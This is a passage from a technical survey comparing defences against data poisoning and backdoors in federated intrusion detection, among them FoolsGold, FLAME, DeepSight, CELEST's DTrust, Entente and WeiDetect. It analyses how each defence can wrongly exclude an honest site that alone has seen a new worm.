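FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble. In the KDDCup99 test with one attacker, it also penalised an honest site as if the two were colluding, and the model became worse at recognising that site's class. An honest site was also affected in a test on digits, where one attacker tried to plant a backdoor that made the model answer "7". The attack rate was 0, but overall accuracy fell below 80% because the model missed many real 7s. The attacker and the honest site with the 7s were both pushing the model towards the same label, so they were probably each other's closest match, in which case pardoning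 could not help the honest site.

Pardoning does matter when there are more attackers. Without it, the attack on five kinds of intrusion still failed, but the model made more errors on the target class. Fung and colleagues attribute the increase to FoolsGold penalising honest sites.

Fung and colleagues divided the KDDCup99 data in a way that suits FoolsGold very well. Each site holds one class, so honest sites differ as much as possible and no two see the same intrusion. FoolsGold also ignores how much data a site has, so the site with 5 examples carries as much weight as the one with 280,000. Few defences give so much weight to the only site that has seen a rare attack. But in a real federation several companies may meet the same worm in the same week, and the KDDCup99 experiment doesn't include such a case. Fung and colleagues did test overlapping data on digits and faces, where the attack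 success rate stayed below 1%, but that rate doesn't show how much weight the honest sites kept.

Attackers who know the method can have two sybils (false identities) add opposite random noise to their updates, so that the updates no longer match but their sum is unchanged. Comparing only the most important parameters defeats this trick. Attackers can also send poison only when their sybils' similarity is low, and send noise the rest of the time. With a similarity limit of 0.01, this took at least ten sybils for every honest site that held contrary data. An attacker would therefore need many sybils to target a common class, but ten might be enough for an intrusion that only one honest site has seen.

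To stop a single attacker, Fung and colleagues suggest combining FoolsGold with multi-Krum at $f=1$, which removes the update farthest from its neighbours. In their digit test, the combination stopped a single attacker and a group of five sybils at the same time. But if only one hospital in a federation has encountered a new worm, its update may be the farthest, and multi-Krum would then remove it.

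### FLAME: the honest majority stays together

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, make no assumption about whether attackers resemble one another. They assume only that fewer than half the sites are malicious and that the honest majority forms one dense group. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It measures the angle between every pair of models with the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Enlarging an update does not change its direction, so attackers gain little here by sending bigger ones.
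2. It runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points, with a minimum group size of $n/2+1$ for $n$ sites. At most one group can be that large. The server keeps this group and drops every other site.
3. It sets a limit $S$ equal to the median length of all $n$ updates, including the dropped ones, and clips the remaining updates to that length.
4. It averages the remaining updates with equal weights and adds random Gaussian noise to every parameter of the new model. The noise has standard deviation $$\sigma=\lambda S,\qquad \lambda=\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}} .$$

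The noise formula comes from differential privacy, a method of hiding any one record's effect on a result. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ hide the effect better. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model which hides the effect of poisoned records well enough has no backdoor, but they prove part of this argument only for linear models. For intrusion detection they set $\varepsilon=395$, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of $e^{395}$. This formally guarantees almost nothing, so the case for adding the noise depends on experiments.

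Those experiments show why FLAME combines filtering, clipping and noise. On Internet of Things traffic with 40 attackers among 100 sites, noise alone removed the backdoor completely only at $\sigma=0.10$, where accuracy on ordinary inputs fell to 54.2%. After filtering and clipping, $\sigma=0.01$ was enough to remove it, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

The traffic came from 78 devices of 24 types in homes and offices. The attackers tried to make the detector classify Mirai botnet traffic as benign. In the table below, backdoor accuracy is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that the model classifies as the attacker intended, and main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that it classifies correctly.

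| Rule used by the server | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | – | 100.0% |
| Averaging | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Krum | 100.0% | 84.0% |
| FoolsGold | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.0% | 87.7% |
| Differential privacy | 14.8% | 82.3% |
| FLAME | 0.0% | 99.8% |

FLAME clearly gives the best combination. But the main-task figures are weak evidence about honest outliers, because each experiment divided the traffic of one type of device among 20 to 200 sites, so a site with a camera was in a federation of sites with the same kind of camera.

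### Which honest sites FLAME drops

FLAME clips only the updates it keeps, so an honest site outside the main group has no influence on that round's model. FLAME also keeps no record of earlier rounds, so it can exclude a site in every round if the site's data remain unusual.

Nguyen and colleagues report a "true positive rate" for the filter, which they define as the share of rejected models that were really poisoned. This measure is usually called precision. It was 59.5% on the device traffic, so about two in five rejected models came from honest sites. On two other datasets, one of Reddit posts and one of small photographs, more than three-quarters of the rejected models came from honest sites.

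The paper does not give the number of attackers behind the 59.5%, but another of its traffic tests used 25 attackers among 100 sites. With those numbers, 59.5% corresponds to 42 rejections, made up of 25 attackers and 17 of the 75 honest sites. FLAME would then have dropped 23% of the honest sites while main-task accuracy stayed at 99.8%.

A harder test shows that high accuracy does not rule out wrongful exclusion. Nguyen and colleagues made 80 of 200 sites attackers and varied their share of poisoned data from 5% to 20%, so that their models would resemble the honest ones. Used alone, the filter rejected only honest sites, and just 33% of the models it accepted were honest. If it accepted all 80 attackers, it also accepted about 40 honest sites and rejected the other 80. With clipping and noise added, the backdoor failed and main-task accuracy reached 100%, even though about 94% of the rejected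 models were still honest. The federation could do without most of its honest sites because they held much the same traffic, but it could not do without the only site that had seen a new worm.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran FLAME without attackers on six device types. It needed 1.67 extra rounds on average, and never more than four, to come within 1% of plain averaging's accuracy. This is a useful check on how much FLAME harms honest training, but again the sites in each run shared a device type.

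They varied the differences between sites only in the tests on photographs. Main-task accuracy was 91.9% when 60% of a site's images came from its own assigned class and 91.0% when all of them did. They note that they measured this in a round when the model had almost finished training. A model that has already learned every class loses little when the server drops a site for one round. This result does not carry over to a new worm, because the model has not learned it yet.

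### DeepSight: what did the model train on?

*DeepSight* addresses a problem close to the hospital's. Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) criticize filters such as Krum's for also removing honest sites with unusual data, which makes the shared model worse for those sites. They want to keep such sites, even when a site's data resemble no other site's.

DeepSight relies on a trade-off that the attacker faces. Training heavily on the backdoor leaves traces in the model that a filter can find. Training on it lightly leaves fewer traces, but the honest sites then outweigh the backdoor in the average. Clipping prevents the attacker from making up for this by enlarging the update, so the filter only has to catch models that concentrate on one task.

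DeepSight looks for this concentration in the last layer of the network, which has one output neuron for each possible answer. Suppose a detector distinguishes ten kinds of traffic and gives each a probability of 0.1 when it first sees a new worm. Training on a worm sample pushes the worm's neuron up by an amount proportional to 0.9 and each of the other nine down by an amount proportional to 0.1. A site that trains only on the worm therefore changes one neuron much more than the rest, while a site with all ten kinds of traffic changes many neurons by similar amounts.

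The server uses three measures:

- Normalized update energies, or NEUPs, record how much the parameters of each output neuron have changed, relative to the other neurons.
- Threshold Exceedings counts the neurons whose change is large enough to pass a threshold. A low count suggests that the training data had very uniform labels, and the server labels such a model suspicious.
- Division Differences, or DDifs, compare the predictions of a site's model with those of the previous global model. The server can use random inputs for this, so it needs no real traffic. *Venomancer* (2024), which tested a backdoor attack against DeepSight, used three sets of 20,000 random inputs.

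The server then clusters the models, using several measures, so that sites with similar training data end up in the same group. It rejects a group if too many of its members were labelled suspicious. *Venomancer* set the threshold at one third. An honest site that the first test labelled wrongly can still be accepted if most of the similar sites passed. Finally, the server clips the accepted updates and averages them.

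### Would a site with one rare attack pass?

An unusual site can still pass DeepSight's test. For example, a hospital that trains on a normal mixture of traffic plus some worm samples will change many output neurons, so it should pass even if no other site has seen the worm.

During an outbreak, a hospital's recent records may contain little except worm traffic. Its model then looks as concentrated as a backdoored one, because the measure depends on how uniform the labels are, not whether they are true. Voting does not help either, because Rieger and colleagues allow for groups with a single member, where the only vote is the site's own label.

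The hospital could make its model look less suspicious by adding more ordinary traffic to its training data, but this would weaken what the model learned about the worm, and clipping and averaging would weaken it further. The honest site therefore faces the same dilemma that Rieger and colleagues set for attackers.

The method also needs a detector with enough possible outputs. If a network has only two, "benign" and "attack", and converts them to probabilities with the standard softmax function, every training example pushes the two output neurons by equal amounts in opposite directions. Both neurons then change by the same amount whatever mixture of labels the site has, so the count can't be used to infer that mixture.

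Rieger and colleagues use network intrusion detection as one of their main examples. They describe an attacker who generates malware traffic while a site is recording training data that its owner believes is benign. The owner may be honest, but the server still receives a poisoned model. They report that DeepSight stopped several of the strongest backdoor attacks with a negligible effect on performance on benign data. But that performance can stay high even if the server has dropped the only site whose data includes a rare attack.

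### Three cases in each system

This comparison of the systems again uses ten sites, in three situations: one honest site has encountered a new worm, one site is an attacker, or two honest sites have encountered the same worm and send almost identical updates. The other sites are honest and have not encountered the worm.

| System | One honest site with the worm | One attacker | Two honest sites with the worm |
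|---|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | full weight | full weight | both at zero |
| FLAME | dropped | dropped if outside the main group, otherwise clipped | both dropped |
| DeepSight | kept if its labels are varied | kept if its labels are varied, then clipped | kept if their labels are varied |

The FoolsGold row assumes that the other honest sites have similarities of about 0.2 with one another. If the two hospitals have a similarity of 0.95, each starts with a weight of 0.05 and ends with 0. The first hospital had full weight while it was the only victim, but its weight drops to 0 when the second reports the same worm, even though a second report should make the warning more credible.

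The outcome changes if the other nine sites are alike. Suppose their similarity is 0.9 to one another and 0.1 to the tenth site. By the formulas above, all nine end with a weight of 0 and the tenth alone determines the new model. That is good if the tenth site is a hospital with a worm and disastrous if it is an attacker. Fung and colleagues rule this out in their convergence argument by assuming that honest sites have low similarity, below 0.38 when $\kappa=1$. The device traffic in Nguyen and colleagues' tests probably did not meet this condition, which may be why FoolsGold failed there. About two-thirds of the sites it rejected in those tests were honest.

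FoolsGold also gives an attacker an easy way to exclude one particular site. If the attacker can see the hospital's update and copies it, as in the mimic attack, the two updates have a similarity of 1 and both weights fall to 0. Fung and colleagues assume that attackers cannot see individual updates, so in their setting the attacker would have to guess the hospital's update.

Under FLAME, the sites that have seen the worm can form the main group only once they are a majority. With ten sites, the smallest permitted group is six, so once six sites have seen the worm, the four that haven't may become the outliers. How well an attacker does depends on skill, since a carefully diluted model can join the main group but must then keep its effect after the clipping and the noise.

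Of the three, only DeepSight can keep both hospitals. But if only one of them has varied labels, half the votes in their group are suspicious. With a threshold of one third, the server then rejects both.

### GShield and FedSecure

Two newer systems continue this line of work on current intrusion datasets. Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, have the server learn what benign updates look like during an initial period that they assume to be free of attackers. In each of these "safe rounds", the server compares the sites' last-layer gradients by cosine similarity and splits the sites into two groups. It takes the larger, denser group as benign and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarities within it. After the safe rounds, it accepts site $i$ only if its similarity score $s_i$ is close enough to this profile:

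$$\frac{|s_i-\mu|}{\sigma}\le z_\alpha ,$$

where $z_\alpha$ is a threshold that the operator chooses.

This procedure excludes honest outliers from the start. The server always makes two groups and uses only one to update the model, even in rounds when every site is assumed to be honest. The profile then stays fixed, so a site that meets a new worm in round 50 must still resemble the benign sites of the first few rounds, before anyone had seen the worm.

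The tests used 50 sites and measured "source class recall", the share of the attacked class that the model still classifies correctly. On CIC-Darknet2020, with five safe rounds and 5% of sites malicious, GShield reached 79.5%, compared with 14.6% to 36.2% for Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and FLAME. With 25% of sites malicious, GShield reached 76.8%, while none of the others exceeded 0.3%. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with 25% malicious, GShield reached 83.7%, compared with 53.0% to 59.9% for the others.

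The advantage is large, but some of the numbers behind it are odd. When the malicious share on CIC-Darknet2020 rose from 5% to 10%, recall improved for all five methods, and FLAME's rose from 36.2% to 74.8%. More attackers should not help a defence, so chance differences between runs may be large. The median also lost almost two-thirds of a class with so few attackers, which is strange. Part of that loss may have come from ignoring the honest sites that held the class. Sameera K. M. and colleagues' run without attackers cannot show whether it did, because they measured only the F1 score.

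Alkazaz (2026), in *FedSecure*, combines a filter with a system of weights. The filter uses DBSCAN, a relative of FLAME's clustering algorithm, to find updates that lie alone, and the server discards them. The server then computes the geometric median of the remaining updates and measures each update's cosine similarity $s_j$ to it. The weight of site $j$ is

$$y_j=\frac{e^{\beta s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta s_k}},\qquad \beta=2 .$$

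If nine sites have a similarity of 1 to the median and the hospital has a similarity of 0, the hospital's weight is $1/(9e^2+1)$, or about 1.5%, even if it passes the filter. In a plain average, its weight would be 10%. Alkazaz intends the weights to reduce the influence of honest sites whose data differ from the rest.

The algorithm might keep or exclude the updates from two hospitals with the same worm, depending on how one reads it. Under the chosen settings, two matching updates are enough to form a group. One line of the algorithm keeps every update that is not an outlier, which would include the pair, but the accompanying description keeps only the main group, which would exclude it. The first reading would also let in any two attackers whose updates match.

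On CIC-IoT2023, a dataset with 33 kinds of attack, FedSecure reached an F1 score of 0.702, compared with 0.431 for Krum, in the hardest setting, where data was very uneven and 40% of sites flipped labels. With equally uneven data and no attackers, FedSecure reached 0.842, against 0.743 for plain averaging and 0.642 for Krum. Removing its filter raised this only to 0.848, so the filter did little harm to the average site. These scores are for the whole detector, so we can't tell from them whether it still caught the rarest of the 33 attacks.

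Some of the reported results also contradict one another. With 30% of sites malicious and very uneven data, FedSecure's final F1 is 0.752 in one experiment, but in another it reaches 0.80 after 98 rounds under the same conditions. In the same passage, Krum also reaches 0.80, although it scored only 0.642 on equally uneven data without any attack.

The server in these tests drew 10 of 100 sites at random for each round. With 40 malicious sites, attackers would outnumber honest ones in about 15% of rounds. Alkazaz acknowledges that a malicious majority could mislead the filter, and that the filter could discard "genuinely benign but atypical behaviour".

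### Attackers who do not coordinate

Work from 2026 has found that attackers can poison a shared model without coordinating. This matters most for FoolsGold, which relies on attackers' updates resembling one another. Attackers acting independently may still send similar updates if they want the same malware to pass as benign. If their aims differ, their updates may be as varied as those of honest sites, and FoolsGold would leave them at full weight.

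FLAME is less vulnerable to scattered attackers, because they cannot easily form a majority group. Nguyen and colleagues split 40 attackers among 100 sites into as many as eight groups, each with its own Mirai backdoor. FLAME blocked every backdoor, and 95.2% of the models it rejected were malicious. DeepSight measures how concentrated each model's training was, so it can also catch attackers with different aims if each trains heavily on one task. Neither method helps an honest site that has just met a new worm, since that site also acts alone and may also have trained mostly on one kind of traffic.

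## CELEST and Entente, detectors for federations of organisations

An organisation joins a federation mainly to learn about attacks that reached someone else first. If the server's defence rejects the first victim's updates, the others lose that benefit, however well the defence stops poisoners. CELEST and Entente handle this risk differently. CELEST's server removes a site whose update makes the shared detector worse at recognising known attacks, while Entente's server keeps every site but limits how much each can change the model.

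### What CELEST learns from web traffic

*CELEST* (Ongun, Boboila and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector for malware that communicates over HTTP, the basic protocol of the web. Malware uses HTTP to receive commands and send out stolen files. Each site collects the HTTP logs at the edge of its own network, and a small neural network labels every log entry as malicious or benign.

The detector uses 5,862 features of each entry, such as the size of the request and the browser named in it. The most useful features come from the web address. CELEST splits an address into parts, such as the domain and the file name, and treats them like words in a sentence. A language tool called FastText then turns these words into numbers, so that similar words get similar numbers. FastText works on fragments of words, so it can handle a domain that no site has seen before, which helps because attackers change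 their addresses often.

Ongun and colleagues score CELEST by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the fraction of the data that is malicious. CELEST scored 0.88 with the address features alone and 0.95 with all features.

### How well knowledge spreads between sites

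The benign traffic came from two university networks that record about 20 million and 9 million HTTP entries a day. Ongun and colleagues added traffic from Mirai, from Gafgyt (another name for BASHLITE) and from a group of seven data-stealing families. Each university trained on one of the three and then faced the one that only the other university had seen. These are the scores at the first university:

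| Malware it trained on | Malware new to it | Own model | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | Data-stealing | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Gafgyt | Data-stealing | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Data-stealing | Gafgyt | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Data-stealing | Mirai | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Mirai | Gafgyt | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gafgyt | Mirai | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The shared model helped most when the new malware had little in common with the old. It helped less with Mirai and Gafgyt, which are so similar that a site that had trained on one could already detect most of the other. However, when the shared model caught 90% of the data-stealing traffic at the first university, it also flagged 1% of benign entries. The networks produced up to 31,000 entries per half-hour even after the team had filtered out popular domains, so that rate could mean about 310 false alarms every half-hour.

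Each university was the only source of one kind of malware in this test, and what it learned about that malware reached the other university. But each of two sites of similar size has about half the weight in the average, while one site among thirty would have about a thirtieth. Ongun and colleagues also ran CELEST with up to 30 sites, but they gave each an equal share of all the malware, so no site was unusual.

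A live trial gives a better idea of how long a warning takes to arrive. In June 2021 the team released a modified Mirai on virtual machines at both universities. Only the first university labelled the attack traffic, so the second could not have detected it with its own model. The shared model's score at the second university was 0.24 after three days of training, 0.83 after six and 0.93 after ten. Training had started two days before the outbreak, so the lowest score reflects about one day of attack data. The warning therefore took several days to become reliable, even with only two sites and no defence holding back the first one's updates. The final model scored 1.0 on a similar outbreak in August and 0.67 in October, when the malware kept changing both its domain and its IP address.

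Someone still has to label a new threat first. In each half-hour round, CELEST picks a set number of entries for a human analyst at the site to review. Half are the entries that the shared model rates most suspicious, and the other half are those least like the site's recent traffic. The entries that the analyst confirms as malicious join the site's training data.

In a test where no site had labels for any of the three kinds of malware, the score for Mirai at the first university rose from 0.19 without this step to 0.48 with 10 entries and 0.87 with 500. Full labels gave 0.97. But 500 entries per round is 24,000 a day, far more than a person could investigate. Ongun and colleagues also assume that the analysts make no mistakes. If an analyst wrongly marks benign traffic as an attack, the site's update will contain the same error as a label-flipping attacker's.

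The journal version, *CELEST* by Ongun, Boboila and colleagues (2025), again reports a threefold gain on data-stealing malware. It also reports that the trial found 42 previously unknown malicious web addresses in one day. VirusTotal, a service that checks files and addresses with many security tools, confirmed them.

### DTrust: does the update harm anyone?

CELEST's defence against poisoning, DTrust, does not look at how far an update lies from the others. Each site keeps a small "trust dataset" of traffic whose labels it is sure of, and tests every new global model on it. Let $L$ be the model's current loss on these data and $L_{\min}$ the lowest loss so far. The site complains to the server if

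$$\frac{L-L_{\min}}{L_{\min}}>T ,$$

where $T$ is a threshold. It sends the server its trust dataset and the number of the round with the best model. The server then takes these steps:

1. It checks with outside sources, such as VirusTotal, that the malicious samples in the trust dataset are real.
2. It confirms that the earlier model does well on the data and the current one much worse.
3. It rebuilds the last global model without site $m$ and measures the new loss $L'_m$. It does this for each site in turn.
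4. If $(L-L'_m)/L'_m$ exceeds a threshold, it removes site $m$ from the federation, undoes that site's updates and contacts the site to find out what happened.

This helps the hospital with the new worm. If the shared model still recognises older malware, nobody complains, and the hospital keeps its full weight even if its update resembles no other, whereas FLAME would have dropped that update.

The server could remove the hospital if learning to detect the worm makes the model forget something else. Suppose a bank's lowest loss was 0.40 and its loss is now 0.50, a rise of 25%. When the server leaves out the hospital, the loss falls to 0.42. The hospital's effect is $(0.50-0.42)/0.42$, or 19%. With a threshold of 10%, the server would remove the hospital even though all its labels were correct.

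DTrust also has difficulty protecting knowledge that only the hospital has. If an attacker trains the model to classify the worm as harmless, only the hospital's trust dataset will reveal the damage. But the first step requires outside confirmation, and VirusTotal may not yet identify the worm as malicious, so the hospital's complaint could fail when the warning is most valuable.

Ongun and colleagues assume that most organisations act in good faith and have the staff and computing power to take part. Honest sites must also be willing to show the server some of their traffic. The server has to see individual updates, because under secure aggregation it could return to an earlier model but could not identify the attacker.

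### What the DTrust tests found

The tests used 30 sites and 48 half-hour rounds. From round 20, the attackers labelled one kind of malicious behaviour as benign and enlarged their updates. A few honest sites, called helpers, had correctly labelled examples of that behaviour, while the other honest sites had no examples of it.

Without a defence, one attacker could do serious damage when there was one helper, but similar damage took five attackers when there were five helpers. This fits the theoretical condition that attackers must be fewer than the honest sites that hold the rare class. The table shows the scores with five attackers and five helpers.

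| Behaviour the attackers tried to hide | No defence | DTrust | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Attack on home routers | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Exploit of the ThinkPHP web software | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

DTrust detected the poisoning in fewer than four rounds each time, and the scores recovered almost completely. Ongun and colleagues do not report how many honest sites DTrust removed. The remaining gaps of 0.03 and 0.05 could come from the rounds lost to the attack or from removing an honest site, and the scores don't show which. The gaps are small enough that the server probably kept most of the helpers.

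In the one-helper tests, one honest site was the only site with a certain kind of malware. But the scores in the table all come from tests with five helpers, and no result shows whether DTrust kept that site. The helpers also knew the behaviour under attack, which gave them a reason to complain about the poisoned model. No test included a site that alone had a new worm and whose update made other sites complain.

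### Entente and unusual networks

*ENTENTE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for detecting intruders who move from machine to machine inside an organisation. Each site turns its logs into a series of graphs, in which machines are points and the connections between them are lines, called edges. A neural network learns which connections are normal and raises an alarm at improbable ones. The team built Entente around two existing detectors, Euler and Jbeil.

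Entente's sites mainly share information about what normal traffic looks like. With Euler, the training period contained no simulated attacks, and randomly generated connections were used in place of malicious ones. The tests therefore do not show whether the first victim of an attack can help the others detect it. The honest but unusual site in this setting is one whose network has an unusual shape, such as a factory where hundreds of sensors send data to one computer.

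Entente gives site $k$ the weight

$$r_k=c_1J_k+c_2S_kD_k,\qquad D_k=\min(\omega,d_k).$$

$J_k$ measures how closely the site's graph resembles an artificial graph that the server generates from the total number of machines in the federation. $S_k$ and $d_k$ are the cosine similarity and the distance between the site's model and an earlier global model. Xu and colleagues set $c_1=0.8$, $c_2=0.2$ and $\omega=5$.

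The weights are meant to limit the influence of sites with outlying data. The first term does this, but the second grows with distance and can do the opposite. Suppose an ordinary site has $J=0.6$, $S=1$ and $d=1$. Its weight is $0.48+0.20=0.68$. An honest but unusual site with $J=0.1$, $S=0.9$ and $d=5$ gets $0.08+0.90=0.98$, so it counts for more than the ordinary site. An attacker who sends a large update may also count for more. Each site also calculates its own $J_k$, so an attacker could report a value of 1.

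This makes the second safeguard, norm clipping, important. Before weighting and averaging the updates, the server limits the length of each one to $M$, which is 5 for Euler. An update's weight cannot exceed $0.8+0.2\times5=1.8$, so one site among four can move the model by at most $1.8\times5/4=2.25$ per round.

### Entente's datasets and results

The tests used three large sets of logs. OpTC covers 814 machines over eight days, LANL (from Los Alamos National Laboratory) covers 17,649 over 58 days, and Pivoting covers 1,015 over one day. None of the logs showed where the machines were, so the team used a clustering program to divide each set into two to five artificial sites. The sites were very unequal in size. In an earlier version of the paper, *ENTENTE* by Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), one division of LANL has groups ranging from 129 to 15,941 machines.

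The main measure is average precision, which is close to PR-AUC. On OpTC with Euler and three sites, Entente reached 83.3%, compared with 65.7% for averaging with equal weights and 70.0% for a single model trained on all the logs.

On LANL with Euler, Entente's average precision was between 0.67% and 0.87%, so nearly all its alarms would be false. A single model trained on all the logs did little better, at 0.89%. On the same data, Entente's area under the ROC curve, which estimates how often a malicious connection ranks above a benign one, was at least 97%. A detector can score well on this measure and still raise mostly false alarms, because there are only 517 malicious edges among a vast number of benign ones. Entente's average precision was much higher on LANL with Jbeil, at 81% to 94%, but the connections it had to detect there were invented rather than real attacks.

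Xu and colleagues compared the shared model with each site's own model on LANL, divided into three sites. Every site gained from joining, as the shared model had the higher average precision at all three. The gain was much larger at the two sites that held 47% and 41% of the malicious edges than at the third.

Sites also learn a great deal from their own firewalls, which record connections to machines at other sites. When Xu and colleagues left these connections out of the graphs, average precision on OpTC fell from 83.3% to 1.0%.

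### Did the norm limit stop the poisoning?

In the poisoning test, a malicious site added the connections of a future attack to its training data so the model would learn to treat them as normal. It then multiplied its update by up to 100. On LANL with four sites, the site chosen as the attacker could see 495 of the 517 malicious edges. Xu and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of malicious edges that the detector misses.

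With the norm limit, the success rate was 9.3% at every attack strength tested. Without it, the rate rose to 40.6% in one run, and the strongest attack made training break down. On OpTC, the rate stayed between 13.4% and 17.7% with the limit. Without it, the weakest attack reached 28.2% and the stronger ones again made training break down.

The limit prevents the worst damage. But it is unclear how much of the 9.3% miss rate is due to the attacker, because every detector misses some attacks and Xu and colleagues give no miss rate for the runs without poisoning. On LANL the rate did not change as the attack grew stronger, and with two attackers working together it was only 7.5%. The detector may therefore have missed most of these attacks even without poisoning.

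A test with privacy noise supports this reading. Adding strong noise on OpTC cut average precision to 24.0%, and the attack had almost no further effect on it. The "attack success rate" was still 38.7%, so the noise probably caused most of the misses.

In runs without attackers, the limit did not consistently worsen detection. With Euler on OpTC, it lowered average precision from 85.0% to 80.8% with four sites but raised it from 78.1% to 82.0% with five. These scores cover the whole federation, so they could hide worse detection at one unusual site.

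### Removing a site or limiting its influence

A norm limit shrinks correct updates as well as poisoned ones. Suppose one of ten sites is a hospital that has encountered a new worm. Its update has a part of size 3 for ordinary traffic and a part of size 4 for the worm, so its length is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. With a limit of $M=1$, the server divides the whole update by 5, and the worm part falls from 4 to 0.8. After averaging over ten sites, the model moves by 0.08 towards recognising the worm, instead of the 0.4 it would move without the limit. The other sites' updates are shorter than 1, so the limit doesn't change them. The limit shrinks the hospital's update most because the model is still wrong about the worm and has the most to learn from the hospital's data.

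How much this matters depends on the length of a round. If the hospital needs about five times as many rounds to get its warning across, the delay may be a few hours in a system like CELEST, which has half-hour rounds, but it could be a month in a federation that trains once a week.

Now suppose one of the other nine sites is an attacker who sends −40 for the worm and nothing else. The norm limit scales this down to −1. The table shows how far the worm parameter moves in one round. A positive number means the model gets better at recognising the worm.

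| Sites the server removes | No norm limit | Norm limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.60 | −0.02 |
| The attacker | +0.44 | +0.09 |
| The hospital | −4.44 | −0.11 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Removing the right site without a limit gives the best result, and removing the wrong one gives the worst. If the server must choose between the two suspects, removal alone does better on average than the limit alone only if the server is right more than about 90% of the time. With a limit in place, a mistake does much less harm, so removal improves the average result if the server is right more than 46% of the time.

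A server with unusual sites may not reach 90%. According to Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), when sites have different proportions of each class, defences often mistake benign outliers for attackers and let malicious updates through.

The limit alone still leaves the attacker slightly ahead, at −0.02, because the attacker can use its whole allowance on the worm, while the hospital has to use part of its own on ordinary traffic. Five hospitals and five attackers would give the same result on a larger scale. This may explain why clipping failed in CELEST's test with five helpers and five attackers, where the score fell to 0.11. Ongun and colleagues could not make the limit much stricter, because lower values seriously harmed the detector's performance on its main task. DTrust with clipping did about as well as DTrust alone.

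Removal also lasts longer than clipping, because a site that DTrust has removed contributes nothing until someone readmits it, while a clipped site can send its message again in the next round. The server contacts the removed site to find out what happened, but only after the removal.

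## WeiDetect and other tests against validation data

CELEST relies on its sites to test the shared model on traffic whose labels they trust. A server with its own labelled traffic can instead test each site's model before combining the models. It can then judge an update by how well the resulting model classifies traffic, even if the update is very different from the others. If only one hospital has seen a new worm, this test could clear its update of suspicion, provided the validation data contain the worm.

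### How WeiDetect chooses sites

Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues (2025), in *WeiDetect*, apply this idea to network intrusion detection. Once the sites have sent in their models, the server works in two phases:

1. It runs each site's model on a fixed set of labelled traffic that only the server can see, and records the model's F1 score, $v_i$.
2. It fits a Weibull distribution, a curve that engineers often use to model when parts fail, to the scores. It then averages the $T$ models that stand highest on the fitted curve and drops the rest.

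The curve has a scale $\lambda$ and a shape $\beta$, which is larger when the scores lie closer together. Its density and its cumulative form, which estimates the share of models that score below $v$, are

$$f(v)=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left(\frac v\lambda\right)^{\beta-1}e^{-(v/\lambda)^\beta},\qquad F(v)=1-e^{-(v/\lambda)^\beta}.$$

The server picks the $\lambda$ and $\beta$ that make the observed scores most likely. Suppose that four of six sites are ordinary, the fifth is a hospital that has trained mostly on worm traffic and become slightly worse at everything else, and the sixth is an attacker. The best fit is $\beta\approx25$ and $\lambda\approx0.884$. If the sixth site is instead an ordinary one that scores 0.88, the best fit is $\beta\approx54$ and $\lambda\approx0.893$ (last column).

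| Site | F1 score | $F$ with the attacker | $F$ without the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Hospital | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Sixth site | 0.75 or 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

With $T=5$, the server drops the attacker in the first case and the hospital in the second. It always drops the same number of sites, whether or not anyone is attacking.

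The Weibull fit has no effect on this choice. $F$ always rises with $v$, so the five sites with the highest $F$ are also the five with the highest F1 scores. The fit would matter if the server instead used a cut-off, such as dropping every site with $F$ below 0.05. This cut-off would keep the hospital while the attacker was present, but drop it once the attacker had left and the remaining scores lay closer together.

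In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) added a Weibull step to a different defence that also scores sites on the server's data. The average backdoor success rate fell from 49% to 37%, but the standard deviation over six runs was about 30 percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance.

Sameera K. M. and colleagues want to keep some honest sites out of the average, along with the malicious ones. They note that a site with too few samples of some classes produces a "low-quality" model that looks much like a malicious one. They report that the two kinds of model look alike midway through training but differ by the end, when many of the honest models have improved. A site that encounters a new worm late in training could fall back into the low-quality group.

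### What the validation data contain

In WeiDetect, the server holds the validation data, which someone has to assemble from "prior knowledge or expert insights". The server keeps only samples that a model already classifies correctly with a probability above 0.9. Even if an analyst supplied labelled samples of a new worm, the server would discard them until the model had learned to recognise the worm.

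The two datasets in the experiments contain no very rare attacks either. CIC-Darknet2020 has 141,530 samples, grouped by whether the traffic uses Tor or a virtual private network (VPN), so none of its four classes is an attack. The version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 used has eight kinds of attack and no benign traffic. Its rarest class, a denial-of-service attack called Slowloris, has 9,908 samples, or 0.7% of the total.

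### What the reported gains mean

The tests used 20 sites with uneven data, three of them malicious. The attackers picked a class and altered some of its samples until the current global model misclassified them, or gave the samples false labels. Target-class recall is the global model's recall on the attacked class, as in the GShield tests.

WeiDetect protected the attacked class well. On CIC-Darknet2020, recall for that class was 76.1% without an attack. When the attackers altered 10% of their samples of the class, recall fell to 3.6% under plain averaging but only to 74.6% under WeiDetect.

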